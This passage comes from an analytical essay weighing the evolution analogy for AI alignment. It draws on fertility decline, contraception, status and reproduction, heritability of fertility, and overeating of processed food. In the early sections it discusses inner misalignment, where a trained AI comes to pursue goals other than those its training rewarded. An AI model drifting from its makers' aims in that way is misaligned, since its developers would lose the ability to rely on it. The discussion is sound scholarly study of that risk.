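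Sotala also imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and lets all of them breed, along with 75% of the intermediate moths and 50% of the dark ones. In this example, each copy of the "pale" gene leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the "dark" gene leaves 32.5. The pale gene has higher fitness, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness rather than paleness.

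Similarly, on Sotala's account, selection gave people desires to have sex, to have children and to protect them, along with many unrelated desires and a way to weigh them all against each other as conditions change. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraception because each child was a heavy burden. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Farmers wanted more children because children could work. If people now have fewer children because other desires weigh more heavily, the inherited system is working as it always has. Sotala concludes that training an AI to care about people resembles selecting humans to care about their children, which most people still do. That would be weak evidence that an AI's good traits will last as it becomes more capable.

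The AI researcher Leo Gao replied in the comments that he agreed with most of these facts, but that the argument for *inner misalignment* still holds. Inner misalignment means that a trained system ends up with a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Gao's argument doesn't require humans to have acquired new drives, because the old ones persist but affect survival and reproduction differently in a modern environment.

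Gao also thinks the breeder is a misleading comparison. The breeder first chooses a colour, then breeds moths that have it. In the wild, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce in their environment. Survival and reproduction are therefore a better description of what selection favours than any one colour is.

A drive that stays the same can lead to very different behaviour. Some drives, such as the urge to breathe, are tied closely to particular actions, while others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Once people understood how diseases spread, these same drives led them to manufacture vaccines on a huge scale and eradicate smallpox. An observer might have thought that humans had suddenly acquired a drive to eradicate diseases.

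Sotala concedes that a behaviour may stop serving its original purpose in new conditions. He rejects the stronger claim that the human record shows AI behaviour will depart from its training goal so far as to be unrecognisable. Gao thinks the weaker claim is enough to cause worry. They disagree largely about policy and outcome, because both accept that human drives have stayed much the same. Sotala's measure cannot detect a change of regime like that of the couple who gain access to contraception, because their drives never change.

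### Three thought experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually welcome the treatment that replaces their children's DNA, and they take this as a sign that people care about children and families rather than genes. Whether such parents count as fit depends on the measure used, as it does for a species taken over by gene A.

| Measure | Gene A spreads through a shrinking species | Parents replace their children's DNA |
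|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Failure | Success |
| A gene's share | Success for gene A | Failure, since no child carries the gene |
| Descendants compared with the most possible | Carriers do better than non-carriers | Depends on whether children without DNA count |
| Persistence | Failure | Success for humanity |

Past evolution cannot settle whether the children without DNA count as descendants. As a commenter on Cannell's essay explains, evolution so far can be described equally well as selecting for copies of DNA molecules or for copies of the same information in any form. The two descriptions differ only for a future in which people give up DNA. Cannell prefers to count the information. His critics object that, if DNA is defined loosely enough, almost any future will count as a success.

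Soares's thought experiment concerns motives. Someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a faculty that serves the same purpose by reasoning. The enjoyment may have helped your ancestors settle in safe places with plenty of food, but the new faculty would do this better. If losing the enjoyment would make you less attractive to partners, the person will make you more attractive to compensate. A creature that cared only about fitness would accept. Soares would refuse, and he expects others to refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with how many descendants they would have.

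This supports his modest claim that people are not literally fitness maximisers, but it doesn't show how many children they have. Somebody could refuse the offer and still raise ten. The experiment tests people's drives, so Cannell could accept its result without changing his verdict on the species.

The last case comes from an online exchange about Yudkowsky's contraception example. One participant suggested that natural selection, if it had feelings, would be "vaguely satisfied" with seven billion humans instead of a million. Even if most of humanity's successors were machines, and only 0.001% of them kept some human DNA out of nostalgia, a galaxy full of them would hold far more copies than the Neanderthals ever left. Another participant asked why selection should be satisfied with seven billion but not with a million, which is more than a thousand. Neither number is special in biology,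 because a rule that favours more over less doesn't define how much is enough. Anyone who calls a headcount a success has to take a threshold from elsewhere. Cannell's comparison with other apes is one such threshold, and extinction is another.

### Whether selection maximises anything

If selection reliably maximised some quantity, we might not need a threshold, because we could judge humans by how close they come to the maximum. Biologists disagree about whether it does. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) notes that the idea has a poor reputation in population genetics, but that researchers in other areas of biology still widely describe organisms as behaving as if they were trying to maximise their fitness.

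Paternotte (2020) distinguishes whether selection maximises something from whether it produces individuals who act as if they were maximising something. Jonathan Birch's *Fitness maximization* (2017) distinguishes four claims about maximisation. Each concerns either the average fitness of a population or the fitness of individuals, and either the point where evolution comes to rest or the direction in which it moves. Birch argues that none of the four claims implies any of the others.

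He uses sickle-cell anaemia to illustrate the difference between populations and individuals. Where malaria is common, one copy of the sickle-cell gene gives some protection from it, but two copies cause a serious anaemia. If people with no copies leave 10% fewer children than people with one, and people with two leave 80% fewer, selection stops changing the gene's frequency once it reaches about 11%. Average fitness is then at its highest, but only about a fifth of people have one copy, the best combination. Two parents with one copy each can still have children with none or two.

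Selection can also lower average fitness. When a bush evolves a trunk, it shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trees spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did. Birch cites models in which a population settles at a point of minimum fitness. Sahotra Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism* (2014), finds it implausible that selection maximises anything closely related to fitness in cases like these, where an individual's success depends on what others do.

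Defenders of maximisation have often cited a 1930 theorem by the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher, which seems to show that selection can never lower average fitness. But Birch explains that the theorem describes the change in average fitness that would occur if each gene's average effect on fitness stayed fixed. In reality, these effects usually depend on which other genes are common, and selection changes which genes are common.

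The biologist Alan Grafen has a different defence, which concerns individual organisms. He has proved mathematical links between changes in gene frequencies and the behaviour that would be best for each organism, and he thinks these links broadly support treating organisms as if they maximised their inclusive fitness. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, are sympathetic to the project but doubt that it supports this conclusion, because the links would still hold if genetic constraints kept organisms from evolving the best available traits. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha concludes that no theory guarantees that selection maximises fitness, so biologists have to make the case from evidence about particular traits. According to Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha also distinguishes treating organisms as agents, which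 is often justified, from treating selection itself as an agent, which often causes confusion. In Big Biology's *Does a porpoise have a purpose?* (2024), Okasha adds that much talk of agency in evolution is metaphorical.

Writers on AI who ask what evolution "wanted" from humans are treating selection as an agent. TekhneMakre came to a similar view during the dialogue with Cannell and stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no long-term plans for humans to spoil. TekhneMakre now calls the human case "selection-misalignment", in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. In "values-misalignment", an agent makes another agent that undermines its maker's goals. AI developers have goals, so they could face both problems. The evolutionary argument depends only on selection-misalignment, which does not require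 selection to maximise anything.

### Choosing the measure before the verdict

The right measure depends on what someone wants to learn about AI. To learn whether training a system for a result makes it want that result, the relevant evidence is how people use their opportunities and which offers they refuse. This evidence is unfavourable, because very few people try to have as many descendants as they can. Population size is more relevant to whether a system with imperfect goals could still leave its makers alive and well, and so far it is favourable. A commenter on Cannell's essay accepts both conclusions as answers to different questions.

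But headcount is a suitable comparison only for a large population of AI systems, because Cannell relies on individual errors averaging out, which they can do across billions of people but not within a single mind. In the comments on *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, someone asked him about a lone superintelligent AI that cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about maximising their descendants. Cannell said he would not call that a success. He compared it to a medieval person taking over the world by magic, and put the chance that human fitness would still score reasonably well at 50% to 90%. He expects power to be spread among many AI systems instead, and his optimism depends heavily on that forecast.

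A gene's share is useful for asking which features a selection process will spread, such as which habits become more common among AI models when developers keep copying the most popular ones. Sotala's measure is useful for asking whether trained dispositions will last. Persistence indicates whether the AI systems themselves will last, but knowing that they will should do little to reassure their makers.

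Both sides can get the answer they want by choosing the measure after seeing the evidence. Cannell writes that his argument does not depend on the details of evolution's target and that anyone whose measure makes humans a failure is deluded. No evidence about present-day humans could count against a view held that way. His opponents can ensure that humans count as a failure by demanding the largest possible number of descendants, which no animal achieves, or by insisting that only DNA molecules count after noticing that people might give them up.

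Developers should choose the standard based on what they need from an AI, before looking at the human record. If they need an AI not to kill everyone, they can ask whether humans have died out. But if they need it to devote most of its effort to its makers' aims, they should ask how much of their own effort people devote to fitness, and the answer will be far less reassuring.

To tell gradual drift from a switch in behaviour, we also have to follow the same measure over time. Population size is poorly suited to this because it can keep growing for decades after couples start having fewer children, especially if fewer people die young. The number of children people raise, compared with the number they could have raised under the same conditions, should change much sooner when a new option such as contraception arrives.

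## Contraception and small families

Women today have fewer than half as many children as women did in the early 1960s. Demographers usually measure this with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates at each age lasted through her life. The world's rate was 5.3 in 1963, according to Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025). The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) gives 4.8 for 1970, 3.3 for 1990 and 2.25 for 2024. The rate fell by about 0.075 a year in the 1970s and 1980s, and by about 0.03 a year after that.

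Where few people die young, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself in the long run. More than two thirds of the world's people now live in countries below that level.

| Region | Total fertility rate, 1994 | Total fertility rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 6.06 | 4.26 |
| Oceania, except Australia and New Zealand | 4.46 | 3.00 |
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 3.96 | 2.71 |
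| Central and Southern Asia | 3.92 | 2.24 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2.98 | 1.80 |
| Europe, Northern America, Australia and New Zealand | 1.63 | 1.48 |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 1.98 | 1.34 |
| World | 2.93 | 2.25 |

These are still the newest full UN estimates. Budget cuts have delayed the next edition until 2027, according to the newsletter *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*. The UN Population Fund's 2026 report, summarised in *UN agency* (2026), gives fertility rates of 2.2 births per woman for the world and 1.8 for Asia and the Pacific.

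The true figure may be slightly lower. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think humanity has probably fallen below replacement for the first time. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they calculate that recent birth registrations suggest a world fertility rate of at most 2.19 children per woman in 2026. They put the world's replacement level at 2.20, because death rates and sex ratios vary between countries. They acknowledge that the gap is well within the measurement error, but some countries are more clearly below replacement. In 2025 the rate was 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico. In the Philippines, national surveys show a fall from 2.7 in 2017 to 1.7 in 2025.

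The fall in births exaggerates the change in how many children survive to adulthood. The human population barely grew for most of history, so the average woman can have raised only slightly more than two children to adulthood, however many she bore. A woman in 1800 who bore five children and lost three left as many as a woman today who has two and loses neither. But the woman today could feed, house and vaccinate six, and the woman in 1800 probably could not have kept many more alive. Relative to the number of children people could raise, reproduction has therefore fallen much more than a count of surviving children suggests.

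### Small families before the pill

The United Nations dates the start of the fertility decline in Europe and Northern America to the nineteenth century, and the pill went on sale in 1960. Fertility fell below 2.1 children per woman before 1950 in Austria, Latvia and Luxembourg, in 1956 in Estonia, and in 1957 in Japan, which had legalised abortion in 1948. Writers on AI often treat contraception as the novel option that separated human behaviour from fitness, but these dates fit that account poorly if contraception means modern contraception.

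European couples limited their families through withdrawal, abstinence, late marriage, abortion and early condoms. Most of these methods were very old. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* examines the change closely in one poor farming area. Short parents, who tended to be poorer, were more likely to limit their families by "stopping", or having no more children after reaching a certain number. Their children grew taller on average, presumably because each got more to eat.

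Couples who stop having children once they reach a certain number are following a different rule from couples who have children a little more slowly. Demographers call fertility "natural" when couples' behaviour doesn't depend on how many children they already have. These couples may still have few births, for example because mothers breastfeed for years, but a couple with six children behaves much like a couple with two.

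In the earlier example of the couple who valued sex more than a child, births fell because a new option arrived. European couples had always had less reliable ways to prevent pregnancy, and large numbers of them began to use these when something else changed. Modern contraceptives were more reliable, and women could use them without a husband's cooperation. They still matter, since unintended pregnancies remain common in countries with high fertility. But they cannot have started the decline in European births, and anyone who treated the invention of a new option as the warning sign would have noticed the decline decades late.

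### Why couples began to want fewer

In *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, the economist Lam (2003) doubts that theories of fertility face a bigger challenge than explaining why births fell while living standards rose enormously. On the simplest evolutionary view, richer parents should raise more children, as better-fed animals do.

According to the United Nations, two processes operated everywhere. As economies moved away from farming, large families brought fewer benefits, more children survived infancy, and parents spent more on each child's schooling, food and health. At the same time, new ideas about family size and the habit of controlling births spread from person to person.

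*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares evolutionary researchers' explanations. One, "adaptive lag", is that natural selection never shaped minds to choose the best family size, because a desire for sex was enough until contraception separated sex from births. Adaptive lag alone does not easily explain the dates of Europe's fertility decline. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues instead that selection gave people a drive for wealth and status and a tendency to weigh these against having another child, because until recently wealth and status kept children alive and helped them to marry. In an economy of wages and qualifications, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's prospects. They keep doing so even though nearly all children now survive and few adults are too poor to have a family.

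Kaplan's account explains the timing better. On this account, parents still invest in their children, which used to raise fitness, but they now invest more than would maximise their number of descendants.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that no single popular explanation covers the recent fall in fertility, which has been greatest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. They suspect that smartphones have sped up the decline more than they have caused it, and they think house prices have opposing effects, since owners gain what renters lose. Their own conjecture, which they call speculative, is that modern life built around large organisations and formal qualifications "makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap." They add that because children come in whole numbers, a very small push can move a generation's average from 1.8 to 1.3. That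 drop requires half the women to have one child fewer, and if many of them were already close to undecided, their wishes need hardly change.

### Whether status still brings children

In many pre-industrial societies, men with more wealth or higher rank had more children, so the drive for wealth and rank was a good proxy for fitness. Liu and Lummaa (2013) date evolutionary biologists' interest in small families to a 1986 paper by Daniel Vining, who observed that high-status families in modern societies do not use their advantages to have more children. Vining called this the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that explains social behaviour by natural selection.

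Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, examined why high status no longer led men to have more children. He asked French-Canadian men about their work, income, partners and sex lives, and found no correlation between their status and their number of children. He then estimated how many conceptions each man's sexual activity would have led to without contraception. Status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in this estimate. High-status men still had more sex with more partners, as one would expect from the old drives, but contraception and monogamous marriage prevented the births that would once have followed.

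This is the most direct evidence that a drive can keep producing behaviour that no longer achieves its target. Its weakness is that the conceptions are hypothetical. Men may exaggerate their sex lives, perhaps more so if they are successful. And without contraception, many of their partners would presumably have been more cautious, so some of the sex would not have happened.

Kaplan and colleagues (1995) studied 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in the early 1990s and also found no association between income and number of children. In some places the relation has reversed. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* describes a group of Chilean women past childbearing age who had 2.7 children on average. Women of higher social position in this group tended to have fewer children.

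More recent studies with better data often find that richer people have more children, at least among men. *The reproductive ecology of industrial societies* used a long-running American survey of people who were young in 1979. Richer men had more children, but women with higher incomes tended to have fewer. According to the paper, the answer depends on many choices about whom to include and how to measure wealth, and other researchers have reached different results from the same survey.

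Nordic countries keep registers of everyone's income and children, which removes much of this uncertainty. The demographer Martin Kolk added up the income that Swedes born between 1940 and 1970 received from age 20 to age 60. Among men, those with higher lifetime incomes had more children in every birth cohort. Among women, those with higher lifetime incomes had fewer children in the oldest cohorts but more in the youngest. The relation reversed largely because women with very low incomes increasingly had few children. Much of the overall pattern comes from the low incomes of people without children. Higher income may not itself cause men to have more children, since poor health can keep a man from both a career and a family, and fatherhood may lead some men to work harder.

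*Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* rules out some of these complications by comparing brothers. Relative to men with an IQ of 100 on the army's conscription test, men in the lowest group had 0.58 fewer children, while men in the highest had only 0.14 more. The result may not hold elsewhere, because *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites a study from Iceland that found a negative relation.

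Whether successful people have more children today depends on their sex, country and generation. A prosperous Swedish man passes on a slightly larger share of the next generation's genes than a poor one does. But he has fewer children than many poor farmers had a century ago, although he could afford to raise far more. If his drive for status still served fitness as it once did, Swedish families should have grown as incomes rose.

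### Whether small families pay off later

Small families might still maximise fitness in the long run. The anthropologist Mace explains in *When not to have another baby* that an animal that reproduced at the maximum rate would not succeed, because parents have to divide their resources among their young. If having two well-educated children led to more great-grandchildren than having six neglected ones, modern parents would have higher evolutionary fitness than they appear to have.

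In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Among landless families, each additional birth added less to a woman's fitness than the one before, because a smaller share of the children in large families survived to have their own. Landowning families showed no such loss. The trade-off between having more children and having them survive to reproduce therefore depended on poverty, so it does not explain well why people much richer than those Finnish farmers have small families.

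Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the modern case thoroughly in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They traced 13,672 people born in a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants to 2009. They also knew the social position of each person's parents and how many children those parents had.

People who grew up in families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, than people from families with seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university. The advantage was larger where the parents already had a high social position, and part of it lasted to the great-grandchildren.

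Having fewer children did not lead to more descendants. Goodman and colleagues estimated each person's fitness by counting living descendants, weighting each by relatedness and by the number of further children that descendant could expect. On this scale, a daughter who can expect one more child adds 0.5, and so does a granddaughter who can expect two. Estimated fitness rose in a straight line with the number of children a person had and did not flatten even among the largest families, so no intermediate family size was best. The people studied had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximised their fitness.

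Kaplan and colleagues reached the same conclusion in New Mexico over a shorter period. Among the men they studied, having a small family led to more education and income for the children but did not maximise the number of grandchildren. The economist Collins points out in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness* that if investing in fewer children raises fitness, it must lead to more children in some later generation. Four generations of Swedes show no sign of such an increase.

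Sweden has had no famine or war on its own soil since 1915, and its welfare state protects poor children better than most. A family's wealth might still save its line in a rare catastrophe of a kind that these records could not include. That possibility is hard to exclude, but parents who stop at two children today need not have it in mind, and the available evidence points the other way. Small families raise their descendants' status but reduce their number.

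### How many children people want

People still want children. The UN Population Fund (UNFPA) surveyed more than 108,000 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries. Its report *Lives, Choices and Futures* (2026) found that two was the most common ideal number of children in five of seven regional groups. Larger ideals were more common in the two groups that cover most of sub-Saharan Africa. According to UNFPA's *Findings Overview* (2026), eight in ten respondents rated the joy children bring as an important reason to have them, a larger share than for any other reason. Poor and rural people are less likely to be online, so the sample does not represent whole populations.

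Few people want very large families. Population Connection's *The “real fertility crisis”?* discusses an earlier survey by the same agency, in which 10% of men and 11% of women wanted four or more children, and 7% to 8% wanted none. Most people thus have a drive that favours fitness up to about two children and then stops. The United Nations notes that people in low-fertility countries tend to have fewer children than they want, and more often remain childless than they intended. Some of this shortfall therefore comes from obstacles such as money, housing and the lack of a partner.

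Sperm donors avoid those obstacles because they can have biological children without raising or paying for them. Donation is therefore a useful test of how much men care about descendants as such. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, and although most banks limit how many families one man may help, few men seem frustrated by the limit. Egg banks also pay, but this is weaker evidence because donating eggs requires hormone injections and a minor operation, and even a woman who wanted many descendants might expect compensation.

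A few men do behave as though they want as many children as possible. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a Dutch man who had fathered more than 500 children to stop donating sperm to any more prospective parents. He may have enjoyed the attention, or the feeling of winning, more than the thought of spreading his genes, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect of such people in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But if his motive is partly heritable, several hundred more people in the next generation may share it.

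### What continued selection should do

Natural selection continues when fertility is low. When nearly everyone survives and people choose their family size, differences in what they want can affect their number of descendants more than they did when hunger and disease limited how many children survived. People who want more children will tend to have more, and if that desire is partly inherited, it should spread.

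The effect depends on heritability, the share of the variation between people that genetic differences account for. Tropf and colleagues (2015) studied 6,758 women in Britain and the Netherlands and estimated that common genetic variants accounted for about 10% of the variation in how many children they had, give or take 5 points. Families also pass on customs and religion, which can spread in a similar way without genes.

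Suppose women have 1.6 children on average, and the variance, the average squared distance from that number, is also 1.6. Large families contribute more children to the next generation, so the average child has a mother with 2.6 children, one more than the average woman. If fathers differ in the same way and heritability is 10%, the next generation inherits a tenth of that gap, and its average rises to 1.7. At the same pace, the average would reach 2.1 after five generations, or about 140 years.

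Collins and another economist, Lionel Page, built this idea into population forecasts in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). The UN assumes that fertility in countries which have completed the transition to small families will settle around a steady long-run level. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with a model in which children partly share their parents' tendency to have more or fewer offspring. In their model, fertility rises again over the generations, and the world's population ends up larger than the UN expects.

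Arenberg and colleagues (2022) object in a research note, *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, that growth also depends on how many children the high-fertility group has and how many of them grow up to live as their parents did. Suppose women in one group have 3 children each, everyone else has 1.4, and replacement is 2. If 60% of the group's children stay in it, the group keeps 1.8 children per woman, so each generation is 0.9 times the size of the last. The rest of the population shrinks faster, so the group's share still grows until it reaches a quarter. Average fertility then stays at 1.8 and the population keeps shrinking. If 80% of the children stay, the group grows and average fertility rises to 2.4.

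The environment may also change faster than selection can respond. Qazinform reports fertility trends from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's study of 236 countries and territories, in which fertility falls by an average of 0.062 births per woman each year. Over a 28-year generation, that is a fall of 1.7 births, seventeen times the gain in the example. Fertility cannot keep falling at that rate, so the effect of selection might show once the fall ends, but nobody knows when that will be. Tropf and colleagues describe a similar conflict in the timing of births. Selection in their data favoured women who had their first child early, but the average age at first birth rose.

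In Uppsala, parents passed on very little of their fertility. Goodman and colleagues found that people from families of seven or more had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families of one or two, after allowing for social position and other differences, and this gap could be due to chance. Selection could plausibly bring fertility back up over several centuries, but a recovery as fast as Collins and Page's argument requires would need stronger transmission from parents to children than this group showed.

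Nothing else seems certain to restore the old balance either. *Terra Incognita* finds no economic force that pushes fertility back to 2.1, and Weil (2024), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, argues that the figure is special only as a matter of arithmetic. People have children for their own reasons, which don't include keeping the population constant.

### Whether a recovery would count against a switch

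If fertility recovers because people who want more children have replaced people who wanted fewer, the recovery would show that selection is still shaping human drives. It would reveal little about the drives people have now, which stopped producing large families when conditions changed. Later correction by selection therefore does not refute the view that behaviour switched when conditions changed. If it did, no departure from fitness could ever count as a switch, because selection always removes the worst performers in the end.

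Birth rates have also recovered far too fast for selection to have changed people's inherited drives. Kazakhstan's fertility rate was below 2.1 children per woman from 1996 to 2003 but above 3.0 from 2020 to 2023, according to the United Nations. American women had little more than two children each in the 1930s and over three and a half in the late 1950s, when condoms and diaphragms were easy to get. These recoveries show that the switch to small families can reverse when circumstances improve, or when people come to see their circumstances differently, so the human case does not support the idea of a threshold that an agent crosses only once.

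### How the record fits the two readings

The four tests give different answers for drives, policy and outcome.

| Test | Drives | Policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | People still seek sex, status and usually some children | More sex no longer means more births, and more income does so only for some groups | Births fell as wealth rose |
| Shape | No visible change | Couples stop at a chosen number | A fairly smooth fall over decades |
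| Breadth | No visible change | Family size changed, while care for each child increased | Fewer births, but better survival and schooling |
| Growth | No visible change | The gap widens as people gain the means to raise more children | Births can recover, but most countries' trends are still downward |

Human drives are consistent with both gradual drift and a switch in behaviour. The record rules out only that people turned against having children, since they want about two and most love the ones they have.

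A modest version of the claim that behaviour switched has a better case than gradual drift. Couples who once had children without counting them began to count and stop, which is a new rule rather than a larger error in the old one. The men Pérusse studied show the same break, since they still had success with women but the births did not follow. The change is narrow, because parents still feed, protect and teach their children, and they put more into each child than their ancestors could. It is also incomplete, because most couples who could avoid having children choose to have some.

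World fertility is the least informative level of evidence, because its steady decline fits both gradual drift and a switch in behaviour. The Spanish families who stopped having children once they had a certain number are better evidence, because they show what individual couples did.

The decline in fertility took about a century in much of Europe and a few decades in Thailand and Iran. It was gradual from year to year, but it spanned three or four generations at most, too few for natural selection to adjust people's existing drives.

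## Processed food and other artificial rewards

Contraception prevents births but leaves the pleasure of sex much as it was. Many other modern products trigger an evolved drive more strongly than anything our ancestors encountered. Biologists use the term "supernormal stimulus" for an artificial cue that produces a stronger response than the natural cue the response evolved for.

### Gulls, oystercatchers and beetles

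The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen made the idea famous in the middle of the twentieth century. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on their parent's yellow bill. Tinbergen and his colleagues found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers, given a choice, tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. These birds respond to a few features, such as redness or size, and no natural bill or egg was ever extreme enough to make this a problem.

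In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described a more damaging case in Western Australia, where males of a large brown jewel beetle were trying to mate with beer bottles discarded by the road. The bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light much as a female's wing cases do. Gwynne and Rentz put out four more bottles, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. The males did not leave unless someone pulled them off, and one kept trying to mate while ants attacked it.

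The male beetle's behaviour switches completely when a bottle appears. Until then, more courtship brings more offspring, but courting a bottle brings none, however long he continues. His drives have not changed, since he still follows his old rule of mounting large, brown, shiny things. Gwynne and Rentz saw only six males on bottles, though, so their report shows that such a switch can happen but not how much it harmed the species.

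### How much more people eat

Processed food is the most familiar candidate for a supernormal stimulus in humans. Ultra-processed foods, such as sweets, breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread, are industrial products that combine extracts of ordinary foods with additives. They supply more than half the calories people eat in Britain and the United States.

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah et al., 2019) reports the first randomised trial of how ultra-processed diets affect the amount people eat. Twenty adults lived in a hospital research ward for four weeks, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers matched the two diets for energy, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. They offered each person about twice as much food as they needed and let them eat as much or as little as they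 liked. Participants ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet, about a fifth more than the roughly 2,500 kcal they ate on the unprocessed one.

Participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant, which is odd if these foods work like the striped rod. But they ate them faster, and the solid food had about 85% more energy per gram. Hall and colleagues suggest that people may eat soft food faster than their bodies can signal that they are full. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (*Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, 2025) gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets that differed in texture, and found that eating speed affected energy intake over two weeks.

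In *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Hall's data to find out why people consumed fewer calories on the unprocessed diet. People on that diet ate 57% more food by weight, according to Fox News' *People lost weight while eating significantly more food*. They filled up on fruit and vegetables and left some of the pasta, steak and cream. So people may overeat processed food less because its taste is irresistible than because it gets past a fairly good system for judging when to stop.

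Later trials have found smaller or less certain effects. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (Louie, 2026) reviews a 2024 Japanese trial along with the American one. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) delivered food to people's homes in England for *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, and both diets followed official advice on healthy eating. Preston, Iversen and colleagues (2025) fixed the amount of energy in a Copenhagen trial to look for effects other than overeating, reported in *Effect of ultra-processed food consumption on male reproductive and metabolic health*.

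| Trial | People | Time on each diet | Extra energy eaten on ultra-processed food | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2019 | 20 | 2 weeks | 508 kcal a day | Up 0.9 kg, against down 0.9 kg on unprocessed food |
| Japan, 2024 | 9 | 1 week | 814 kcal a day | 1.1 kg more gained than on the other diet |
| England, 2025 | 55 | 8 weeks | 327 kcal a day, from food diaries | Down 1.05%, against down 2.06% on minimally processed food |
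| Copenhagen, 2025 | 43 | 3 weeks | None, by design | 1.3 to 1.4 kg heavier than after unprocessed food |

In the English trial, people lost weight on both diets, probably because both were healthier than what they normally ate. The food diaries may exaggerate the difference in intake, since people are poor at recording what they eat. SciTechDaily's *Eat More, Weigh Less* (2025) gives estimated daily energy deficits of 290 kcal on minimally processed food and 120 kcal on ultra-processed food, which correspond to the weight changes. The gap of 170 kcal is about 8% of the 2,122 kcal a day that participants reported eating before the trial.

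Another trial, *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025), compared two weeks on a diet that was 81% ultra-processed with two weeks on a diet with no ultra-processed food, in people aged 18 to 25. After each diet, they ate freely from a buffet. The group as a whole ate no more after the ultra-processed diet, but those aged 18 to 21 did, according to Virginia Tech's *All you can eat* (2025). With only 27 participants, the difference between age groups could easily be a fluke.

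*Even when calories and nutrients match* (Dolan, 2026) describes a newer trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a whole-food meal with nearly the same nutrients. This result concerns how the body handles a meal and does not show whether people will eat too much.

Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026) make the sharpest criticism in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*. They point out that energy intake on Hall's ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, and they calculate that the gap between the diets would have closed within another two weeks. That estimate seems too short, because intake on the unprocessed diet also appears to have drifted down slightly, and the gap shrank only from about 557 kcal in the first week to 459 in the second. At that pace, the gap would have taken about four more weeks to close. The weight difference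 after eight weeks in the English trial also suggests a more lasting effect, although Rutigliani and colleagues note that it appeared only in the first of the two diet periods.

Obesity in the United States rose from about 12% of people in 1980 to almost 35% in 2016, while the share of ultra-processed food in the diet hardly changed. This makes it doubtful that processing explains the whole rise, although people could still have eaten more in total, or the products themselves could have changed.

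The error in human eating therefore seems to be between zero and a fifth of daily energy, and is probably nearer a tenth in ordinary life. Even a tenth would matter, because by a common rule of thumb, every extra 24 kcal a day, kept up for years, eventually adds about a kilogram of body weight. An extra 170 kcal a day would add about 7 kg. The gain then levels off, because a heavier body burns more energy.

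### What extra weight does to fitness

To count overeating as a departure from evolutionary fitness, we need to know how it affects survival and the number of children people raise. Calorie intake and body weight are not measures of fitness in themselves. For most of history, people who stored more fat were probably more likely to survive a bad winter.

The Prospective Studies Collaboration, which pooled 57 studies in 2009, found that moderate obesity shortens life by two to four years, and very severe obesity by eight to ten. Most of those years are lost after people have finished having children. A grandparent who dies early can't help with grandchildren, so obesity still reduces fitness through early death, but much less than it harms health.

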